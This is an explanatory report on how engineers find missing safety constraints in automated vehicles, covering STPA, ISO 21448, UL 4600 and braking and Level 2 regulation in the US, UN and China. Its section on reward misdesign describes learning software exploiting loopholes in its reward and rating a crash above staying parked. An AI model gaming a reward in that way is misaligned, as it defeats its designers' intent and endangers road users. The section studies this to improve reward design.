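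Testers could tell the two apart by changing the recorded scene. They could have the car approach from a side street, put the bus on the far side of a four-lane road, or have other drivers pass first, as they did in Austin. The car should stay still in every case. They should then switch off the bus's signals and check that the car moves, because software that stops near every yellow bus has not learned the rule either. Another test would give the car a wrong answer from a remote assistant while its cameras show flashing lights. The people who wrote the fix should not choose the variations, because they will tend to test the cases they already had in mind.

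Such tests would still miss situations nobody thought of, so the company also needs to measure how many violations its vehicles commit on the road per stopped school bus they encounter. This rate can't be calculated from citation counts alone because they don't include the number of encounters. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

A record with no violations is weak evidence unless it covers many encounters. Meeting 300 stopped school buses without a violation would give about 95 per cent confidence that the true violation rate is below 1 per cent, assuming the encounters are independent and typical of future ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo would also have to count encounters involving a remote assistant separately, because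 they are a small share of the total and a good overall rate could hide a poor one among them.

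## How engineers look for constraints that nobody wrote down

Ordinary testing rarely reveals a constraint missing from the specification. To find one, engineers have to compare the specification with what people expect of the vehicle, most of which is unwritten. Several methods guide this comparison.

### The gap between intention and specification

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. It gives three causes. The surroundings may be too varied and changeable to describe fully in advance, as on a city street. The system may be too complex for its makers to predict. The makers also give the system decisions that people used to make, so they have to specify judgements that human drivers never needed in writing.

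Cruise's engineers had to turn the caution a driver would show after hitting someone into a written rule, and their rule depended on the point of impact.

Developers can narrow the gap by limiting the roads and weather in which the vehicle drives, by confining machine learning to well-defined tasks, or by leaving some decisions to people. As Burton and colleagues acknowledge, these measures make the vehicle less useful or more expensive. They also don't close gaps within those limits. Uber kept its test cars to mapped routes, but people crossed those routes midblock.

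### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. It is of little help when a car is hazardous even though it works as designed. Cruise's consultants found no fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, and Ford said investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise.

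A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these cases. It defines that safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in the specification or in how well the system performs. Uber designed its software to assign a crossing goal only to pedestrians near crosswalks, which was an insufficiency of specification. The Ford in Philadelphia was supposed to recognise stopped cars but registered one only 0.4 seconds before impact, which was an insufficiency of performance.

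The standard applies to emergency braking and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It also covers remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions, including a mistaken answer about a school bus's lights. The standard includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking away from the road during hands-free driving. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so a manufacturer that classes a common habit as abuse doesn't have to design for it.

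ISO 21448 offers guidance and a framework for arguing that a system is safe. It applies to systems in series-production vehicles, so it would not strictly have covered Uber's experimental software even if the standard had existed in 2018. According to ISO's record, the standard has been due for revision since October 2025.

### STPA: asking when a command is dangerous

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards before an accident. It looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may all be working properly (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). In one of the handbook's examples, a local company in Washington State had fitted hire cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and although no part had failed, nobody could drive the cars off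 at the other end.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Turn each hazard round into a constraint on the whole system.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what commands each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would create a hazard, and write a constraint against it.
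4. Work backwards to the reasons why a controller might issue that command, or why the vehicle might not carry it out.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe: it is missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. Every entry must include the circumstances that make the command dangerous, because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design.

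Leveson and Thomas apply this to an aircraft crew's command to switch off the unit that controls automatic braking and anti-skid. It is dangerous to leave the unit on if it is malfunctioning, or to switch it off if it is working and the aircraft needs anti-skid.

### A worked example: from Volvo's brakes to Uber's

Engineers have already applied STPA to emergency braking in automated cars, for instance in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, by Sharma, Flores and colleagues. The example below, on the handover of braking in Uber's test car, is the writer's own and covers only one command.

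The loss to prevent is the death or injury of a road user. The hazard is that the car approaches a person in its path without braking as hard as it can. The three controllers that could apply the brakes are the operator, Uber's automated driving system and Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB). The command is "switch off Volvo's AEB", which took effect whenever Uber's system started driving.

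| How the command can be unsafe | What could happen in Uber's car | Constraint that results |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Both systems run, their radars interfere, and the brake module has no rule for conflicting commands | The systems must not run together until engineers have separated the radars and set a priority |
| Present when it should not be | AEB goes off, but Uber's system brakes less hard for the same hazard or not at all | AEB must stay on unless its replacement does everything it did |
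| Mistimed | AEB goes off before Uber's system is ready to brake | One system must always be ready to brake |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single command; AEB staying off too long is a late "switch on" command | Analyse "switch on" separately |

The first two rows conflict. In the car as Uber had built it, leaving AEB on and switching it off were both dangerous, so no setting could satisfy the constraints. The engineers would have had to change the radars and brakes, as they did after the crash, or improve Uber's own braking before testing on public roads.

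The second row leads to a general rule that nobody may remove a protection without replacing its full function. Uber's system could brake for obstacles, but Volvo's also warned the driver early, braked harder, and braked to soften a collision it could not prevent. An engineer who had to list these functions and find the replacement for each would have found gaps that a check for braking alone would have missed.

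The same rule applies to a staffing change at Uber. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then cut the crew to one after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. The tablet replaced the second person's note-taking, but not their ability to help watch the road. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

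Leveson and Thomas keep a dangerous command in the analysis even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail too. Uber therefore could not have left one out on the grounds that the operator was there to brake. In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why an operator might not brake. The operator may not know that the software is withholding the brakes, since it gave no alert when it began to do so. Or she may have stopped watching after many uneventful trips. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer.

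Two further constraints follow. The software must alert the operator as soon as it withholds braking, and the company must check that operators are watching the road. The alert alone would have helped little in Tempe, because it could have come only 1.2 seconds before impact.

STPA has become more established since then. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists references to it in an aviation standard, in the first version of ISO 21448 and in SAE standard J3307, published in 2025.

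### Safety cases under UL 4600

A list of constraints has limited use unless someone checks that the vehicle meets them. A safety case, which California now requires, presents that check as claims, arguments and evidence. The main standard for self-driving vehicles is UL 4600, first published in 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties the argument to a specific use and environment, so a case made for one city does not automatically hold in another.

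Suppose Uber had claimed that its car would brake for a pedestrian at least as well as the standard Volvo. It would have had to show that the software recognised people away from crosswalks, predicted their paths and could use the full force of the brakes. Track tests might have supplied some of the evidence, but a reviewer could have rejected the claim about the brakes just by reading Uber's limits on deceleration.

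UL 4600 prescribes the topics that a safety case must address and gives lists of prompts, but it does not prescribe a stopping distance or a type of sensor. Koopman, who helped lead its development, described it as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned" in UL's announcement of the standard. The prompts are useful because a developer could otherwise argue well for the claims it had thought of and never notice that one was missing.

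Both the developer and an independent assessor check conformance with the standard. The independent check matters because developers choose the claims and collect the evidence themselves. The standard covers products that operate without human supervision, so it does not apply to partial automation such as BlueCruise or Autopilot.

### Who has the job of asking?

People need time and authority to use these methods. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations had that task alongside other duties and had no experience in safety management.

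In the worked example, the decision to switch off Volvo's system involved radars, brakes, prediction software and the operator's workload. Engineers in any one of those areas could have had a sound reason for their part of the design without seeing what the car had lost overall, so somebody had to be responsible for the design as a whole.

The NTSB traced all of Uber's contributing factors to the company's "inadequate safety culture". These factors included ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

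By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. It moved operator training and operational safety into that department, and made both teams independent of the people developing and testing the software. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Uber also went back to two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted an inattentive operator and sent a report to a supervisor.

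Uber had also begun to build a safety management system, a company-wide arrangement common in aviation. It has four parts: policies that assign responsibility, a process for assessing risks, regular checks that the safeguards work, and training and communication. Uber expected the work to take until 2024. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but the plan had only just started when it made that judgement.

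### Rewards that leave something out

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the specification problem to a later stage. Software can learn from examples or from trial and error, so engineers don't have to write down every rule of good driving in advance, but they then have to demonstrate that what the software learned matches what they intended. A learned classifier may give an 83 per cent probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person.

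In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and learns to maximise a score called the reward, so the reward acts as a specification. If the reward leaves out an outcome, such as harm to a cyclist, the software won't learn to avoid it unless something else in the reward happens to discourage it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for such scores and applies them to 19 research papers on driving, ten of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw, but the other four give only warnings.

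| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the score reward habits rather than outcomes? | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a trip that ends in a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Can the software exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; one car clung to the centre of the track |
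| Is an outcome missing? | No count given |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process had |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Rewarding habits can backfire because a habit that is usually safe may be dangerous in some situations. For example, the penalty on lane changes in one paper would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

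The second check needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points for progress and a collision loses 20. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car scores 0. Given only those two options, software that maximises its score would set off and crash.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 corrects the order, since the crash now scores −950. But the score may still tolerate frequent crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

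*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Here *G* is the total score for a trip. With these numbers, 0 = 100*p* − 950(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.905. This equals 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres counting the half-finished trip. A car that crashed less often would score better by driving than by staying parked. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points.

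Small penalties are practical because software that is still learning crashes often, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its proper value.

These were research systems, one of them for a racing video game, so the results do not show how commercial robotaxis weigh a crash. But the checks apply more widely because conventional planning software also compares scores. A similar test on Waymo's "damage score" would check whether the planner scores steering around a utility pole as better than hitting it. The problem continued after the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to how designers choose the reward.

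### Adding rules to end-to-end models

Much recent work concerns end-to-end models, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or driving command. Such a model may have no separate planner in which an engineer can write "stop for a school bus". *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of how well driving models obey traffic signs, notes that learning-based planners do not explicitly include traffic rules in their training objectives. Developers usually rely on training examples to convey the rules, or filter the planned paths afterwards.

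To test for a rule, engineers first have to state it precisely. *ScenicRules* (2026) does this for driving scenarios with formulas such as:

**G**[*T*₁, *T*₂] (for every vulnerable road user *j*: *p*₀(*t*) ∩ *p*ⱼ(*t*) = ∅)

**G** means "at all times" between *T*₁ and *T*₂, *p*₀ is the space the car occupies, and *p*ⱼ is the space person *j* occupies. The formula requires that the two spaces never overlap during that interval. A separate rule requires a minimum time to collision, so a near miss also counts as a violation.

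Each rule has a score for how badly the car broke it. For collisions, the score uses kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. A car has nearly three times as much energy at 39 mph as at 23 mph, but a test that recorded only "hit" or "not hit" would rate the two impacts the same. Under the graded score, braking before an unavoidable crash improves the result, whereas Uber's design gave such braking no value.

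*ScenicRules* also arranges its rules by priority. This would help reviewers spot a conflict like the one in Waymo's software, where the rule against blocking buses could override the rule to stop for them. But the written priorities can be wrong, and the software still has to recognise which rule applies.

Engineers can also check the model's commands while the car is moving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that compares each proposed command with explicit traffic-safety rules. If the command is unsafe, the guard replaces it with the closest safe alternative. Developers can add the guard without retraining the model, which makes it easier to correct a missing rule.

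However, the guard depends on the model's own information about the scene. If the model mistakes a pedestrian for a roadside object, a rule about pedestrians will not apply. A guard that replaces commands can also introduce a new conflict, so adding one needs the same analysis as removing Volvo's AEB.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that most public evidence of safety still consists of benchmark results and that formal guarantees have progressed far less. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need a mechanism to monitor or constrain the learned planner.

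### Would the methods have worked beforehand?

A missing constraint is easy to find after a crash has revealed it. Hindsight weakens the worked example above, because its author knew what had happened in Tempe. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, also knew the outcome when it applied a related accident-analysis method to the same crash in 2019. Peter Ladkin was also judging in hindsight when he wrote, in the message to which Driscoll replied, that proper hazard identification would surely have revealed both the unsuitable object classes and the lost tracking history.

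Some of the standards came too late for Uber, including the first version of ISO's guidance on intended functionality, which was published in January 2019, ten months after the crash. But STPA already existed, and Uber already knew that people might cross midblock, because it was training its operators to watch for them. The objection that a hazard is obvious only in hindsight is stronger for Cruise, where the hazard depended on an unusual sequence of two collisions. Even there, engineers did not have to foresee the sequence to ask whether a car should move when it may have hit someone and has not located that person.

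A fair test would give analysts a design without telling them about its accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of this kind, only the analysts using STPA found the cause. This is the right sort of evidence, but Leveson and Thomas helped develop the method, and their handbook gives no figures. Such a test should also count the other hazards the analysts listed, because a team that finds the right one among a thousand may still not fix it in time.

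No list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their list of four ways a command can be unsafe "provably complete", but this covers only the categories. An analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe, and one who considered only people in front of the car would miss the hazard of a person underneath it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* likewise describes the requirements of UL 4600 as necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

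The best approach is to write constraints that do not depend on a complete list of crash sequences. The rule that Cruise's software lacked, "Stay still until you know where the person is", covers sequences that nobody has imagined. Engineers can measure how often such a rule holds up traffic needlessly and decide how much needless delay to accept.

There is little evidence that these methods reduce crashes, which is the hardest objection to answer. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more possible causes than older methods and took less time and money, but finding more causes does not necessarily lower the crash rate. A direct comparison would be difficult because serious crashes are rare and a company that analyses hazards carefully probably differs from its competitors in other ways. *A system safety assurance framework* mentions an estimate that automated vehicles would need more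 than 11 billion test miles to demonstrate their safety, and argues that the situations a vehicle meets matter more than the distance it drives.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing the methods themselves. They could remove a constraint from simulated driving software, give the software to several teams using different methods, and see which teams notice. They could also compare how many failures each method's test scenarios expose before release. Both tests would show whether the methods find omissions that ordinary testing misses, though neither would prove that the roads had become safer.

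## What the law requires, and what crash data can show

The United States had no standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) at the time of the Tempe crash. NHTSA has since written one, but manufacturers don't have to meet it yet. The European Union has required AEB on new cars since July 2024, according to newmobility.news' *China mandates automatic emergency braking, four years after Europe* (2026).

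The cars that crashed in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia all had automatic emergency braking (AEB), so requiring it would not by itself have prevented those crashes. The rules also have to specify which hazards AEB must brake for, who may turn it off, and whether the car's automation may keep driving without it.

| Rules | Must the car have AEB? | May the driver turn it off? | May Level 2 assistance run with it off? |
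|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, late 2026 | No | Yes, if the car has a switch | Yes |
| US standard FMVSS 127, once it applies | Yes | No, apart from police vehicles | Only where AEB may be off at all |
| UN Regulation 152 | Only where other law requires it | Yes, at very low speed, until the next start | Not addressed |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes | As under Regulation 152 | Probably not |

### The American braking standard

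Congress ordered a crash-avoidance standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) gives its main requirements. A vehicle must avoid hitting another vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for another vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

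The standard bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. Ford would therefore have to remove the switch from the Mustang Mach-E, but only in cars built after the standard takes effect. The standard still allows a control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, to turn AEB off as a side effect.

That deadline may change. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024, and the agency left it largely unchanged. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the new administration reviews the standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031 instead of September 2029, with an extra year for small ones. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands.

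NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on needless braking, the problem that led Uber and Ford to hold their systems back.

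Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group found the decision especially confusing because the government is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The two policies are somewhat inconsistent, although a driverless car can carry more expensive sensors than a family car.

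Morrison noted that almost all new light vehicles already have AEB. The delay therefore mostly affects how well AEB works at high speed and in the dark, the conditions in both Ford crashes.

### Which of the earlier crashes the standards would cover

Most countries outside North America base their vehicle rules on regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and vans, and its original text requires much less than FMVSS 127. AEB must respond to vehicles only between 10 and 60 km/h (6 and 37 mph), and to pedestrians only between 20 and 60 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h must be able to stop for a stationary car, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the car at 35 km/h or a pedestrian at 45 km/h. All the tests take place in daylight.

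The table compares both standards with crashes described earlier. The matching is the writer's own.

| Crash | Hazard | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 43 mph | Pedestrian crossing at night | Must brake | Above the required speed range |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 72 to 75 mph | Stopped car | Must brake, but need not avoid the crash | Above the required speed range |
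| Culver City, 31 mph | Fire engine stopped at an angle | Test vehicle faces the same way as the car | Speed within range, but the test target is a car |
| Williston and Delray Beach, about 70 mph | Lorry crossing the road | No avoidance test | No requirement |
| Mountain View, 71 mph | Crash attenuator | No requirement | No requirement |

FMVSS 127 defines the vehicle ahead as one facing the same direction in the same lane, which leaves out a lorry turning across the road. A car could therefore meet the standard and still fail as the Teslas did at Williston and Delray Beach.

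For the Fords, the standard might have made the crash less severe. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 45 metres on the NTSB's braking assumptions, so a car that only just passes the test has to recognise a stopped vehicle from about that far away. The NTSB estimated that braking from almost the same distance would have roughly halved the impact speed in San Antonio. A car that barely met the standard might have slowed as much, if it had recognised the Honda at night as early as it recognised the test vehicle.

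In Tempe, a better factory braking system would have made no difference while Uber kept it off. FMVSS 127 applies to the vehicle as sold, although AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that NHTSA also expects repair businesses and companies that modify new vehicles not to make them noncompliant. It is less clear how far that would bind a developer converting its own test cars.

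### May assistance run with emergency braking off?

Regulation 152 lets manufacturers provide an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but restricts its use. Turning AEB off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while AEB is off, and AEB turns back on at the next start. The driver can still interrupt a single braking action, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. The switch reflects a concern, stated in the regulation's introduction, that frequent needless braking could encourage drivers to turn the system off.

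Assistance systems come under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems and calls them driver control assistance systems. Three of its provisions bear on AEB:

- The car must have AEB.
- While assistance is active, it must not deactivate or suppress the braking of "activated emergency assistance systems".
- Assistance may become active only if those other safety systems "are functional".

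The second provision stops the software from switching AEB off, as Uber's did, but it applies only to an AEB system that is already activated. Whether a driver may turn AEB off first and then start the assistance depends on the word "functional". If it means "working at the moment", the assistance must stay off, but if it means only "free of faults", an AEB system that the driver has switched off could still meet the condition. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the condition is meant to ensure that the other protections are available, although the regulation could have used the clearer term "switched on" and does not.

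The driver can turn AEB off only at very low speed, so the question arises mainly when the driver does so before starting to drive.

Regulation 171 is also stricter about speed than US rules. It bars systems that let the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit, such as the 20 mph that Ford offered. When the system detects a lower speed limit, it must reduce its maximum speed, though the manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject the change. The driver can still choose a speed above the limit, but the car must then show a warning. In Philadelphia, a car that met the regulation would have started to slow for the 45 mph signs unless the driver stopped it.

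The regulation turns some soft constraints into hard ones. A manufacturer must declare the limits within which the assistance works, and if the system detects that it is outside them, it must stop assisting. If Tesla had declared road type as a limit, a car that could recognise an unsuitable road would have had to stop assisting there. The manufacturer chooses the limits, but an approval authority examines them before the car goes on sale, and the manufacturer must justify any limit the system can't detect.

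The required checks on the driver may come too late to prevent a crash. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and make the warning stronger within another three. The Ford driver in San Antonio spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen, so a warning at the five-second limit could have come at about the moment of impact. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, but it doesn't set a number.

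UNECE has already loosened the original text. A first set of amendments allows systems that start manoeuvres themselves and don't ask the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). When a working group discussed a second set in January 2026, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting team replied that each set added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The minutes, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), record a request for safety data from all delegations, which suggests that regulators were extending the rules without much data on safety.

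### China's rules for Level 2 systems

About 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2. In July the industry ministry announced a compulsory safety standard for these systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists three types of system: those that stay in one lane, those that can use several lanes, and those that follow a navigation route, like the one in the Xiaomi crash.

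Ma (2025), in *组合驾驶辅助*, writes that the September 2025 draft followed a widely discussed crash that had damaged public trust in the technology. Under the draft, a car would have to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and suspend the assistance for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The system could start only within the conditions that its manufacturer had declared. Testers would use 46 typical scenarios, including work zones, and drive for 72 hours on each type of road. The final standard may differ.

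Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes the final version of the requirements as combining track tests, road tests and document review, but mentions no rule that automatic emergency braking (AEB) must be on. AEB becomes compulsory on light vehicles only on 1 January 2028, under a separate standard described in SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. China will therefore regulate combined driver assistance for a year before it requires AEB on all light vehicles.

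### What the NTSB asked the federal government to do

After the Ford crashes, the NTSB wrote to Ford, the US Department of Transportation and NHTSA. In its letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked the department for guidelines on Level 2 systems that cover the "integration and concurrent engagement" of AEB, speed assistance and driver monitoring, meaning that these protections should be on whenever the automation is. Regulation 171 already requires part of this for approval. American guidelines would be weaker because manufacturers could ignore them.

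The NTSB asked NHTSA for binding rules. One would require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that all new cars have technology that detects a drunk driver and limits or prevents driving. That request is relevant to the Philadelphia crash, where alcohol was part of the probable cause.

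The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it has had little success with similar requests. In the same letters, it replaced three recommendations from 2017 on what data automated vehicles should record and report, closing the old ones as "Unacceptable Action".

### Tesla's Cybercab and standards that may not apply

A US manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and does not need government approval before selling them. It must therefore decide which standards apply to an unusual design.

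Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met all applicable standards. On 3 September 2026, it began carrying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far the certification rests on Tesla's judgement that some standards are "inapplicable".

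Such a judgement can be reasonable. A rule about the position of a brake pedal has little point in a car that no passenger can drive, and Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the pedal requirement for highly automated cars. But an old rule may also provide a protection that was never written down separately. A brake pedal gives a person in the car a way to stop it. If the manufacturer removes the pedal because nobody will drive, somebody should ask how a person in the car could now stop it. Uber should likewise have asked what would replace the protection provided by Volvo's AEB and by the second person in the test car.

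The query is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong, and nobody has linked it to a crash.

### What a car records about its own crash

Investigators can establish that a protection was off or missing only if the car kept a record. The Ford module that should have stored the sensors' detections kept nothing from the San Antonio crash and only two seconds of data from the Philadelphia crash.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to record whether its systems were available and engaged, whether they failed to start, what alerts they gave and whether they had faults. These records would quickly settle some questions, such as whether AEB was on. But the list of minimum data does not include the objects the sensors detected or the software's confidence in them, so a compliant car's data could still fail to show whether it had detected the Honda in San Antonio. A longer list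 would not help either if the module lost power, as Ford suggested had happened there.

The Chinese draft went further, requiring cars to record information about their surroundings as well as the actions of the car and driver, and to lock the data after a collision so that nothing could overwrite them.

### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's other source of evidence is Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the driver took over, or the system switched itself off, shortly before impact.

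The reporting thresholds depend on the type of system. At first, a company had to report a Level 2 crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For an ADS, it also had to report minor crashes. Under a June 2025 amendment, towing alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, minor ADS crashes count only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and companies have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. A fall in reports since then may therefore be due to the rule change rather than to safer vehicles.

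A company can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, a small number for a manufacturer with well over 100,000 cars equipped for hands-free driving. The NTSB identified manufacturers' poor awareness of reportable crashes as a safety issue and asked NHTSA to require that Level 2 cars automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes.

Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first one's cars alert it after every crash, while the second relies on customers and the police and learns of only 30. The first would appear more than three times as dangerous. Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, because the order does not require manufacturers to report the miles driven with each system on.

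### Why investigated crashes can't give a rate

The NTSB picks only a few road crashes to investigate, so its cases can't show what share of all crashes involves a missing constraint. They also leave out every time the same constraint was missing but no crash happened, because the driver braked or the road was empty.

This selection also distorts conclusions about drivers. The driver was not paying attention in nearly all the Level 2 crashes described earlier, but this does not show that nearly all users of these systems are inattentive, because attentive drivers would usually have avoided the crash and so would not appear in the sample. A detailed investigation can show how one car lost a protection, but researchers also need to count uneventful trips to learn how often that happens.

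### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a person at the wheel for researchers to calculate a crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divides the company's crashes up to January 2025, taken mostly from its reports under NHTSA's order, by the miles driven. It compares the result with human crash rates, drawn from police records, on similar streets in the same cities.

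Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 per cent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. Chance or small errors in the human figures can't easily explain differences this large. They are good evidence that this fleet injured fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have.

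Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, though anyone can check the crash reports because NHTSA publishes them. The human crash rate is less certain because drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many injury crashes were missing. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car with good automatic emergency braking would be a tougher benchmark. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's construction-zone incidents happened in 2026.

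Deaths were too rare to compare. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average driving would result in about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have about an even chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

The result does not apply to other companies' robotaxis, and still less to Level 2 systems, which depend on a driver. It also can't show that a particular constraint is present. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so those violations don't appear in a crash rate. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still lack a constraint that matters when a child steps out from in front of a bus.
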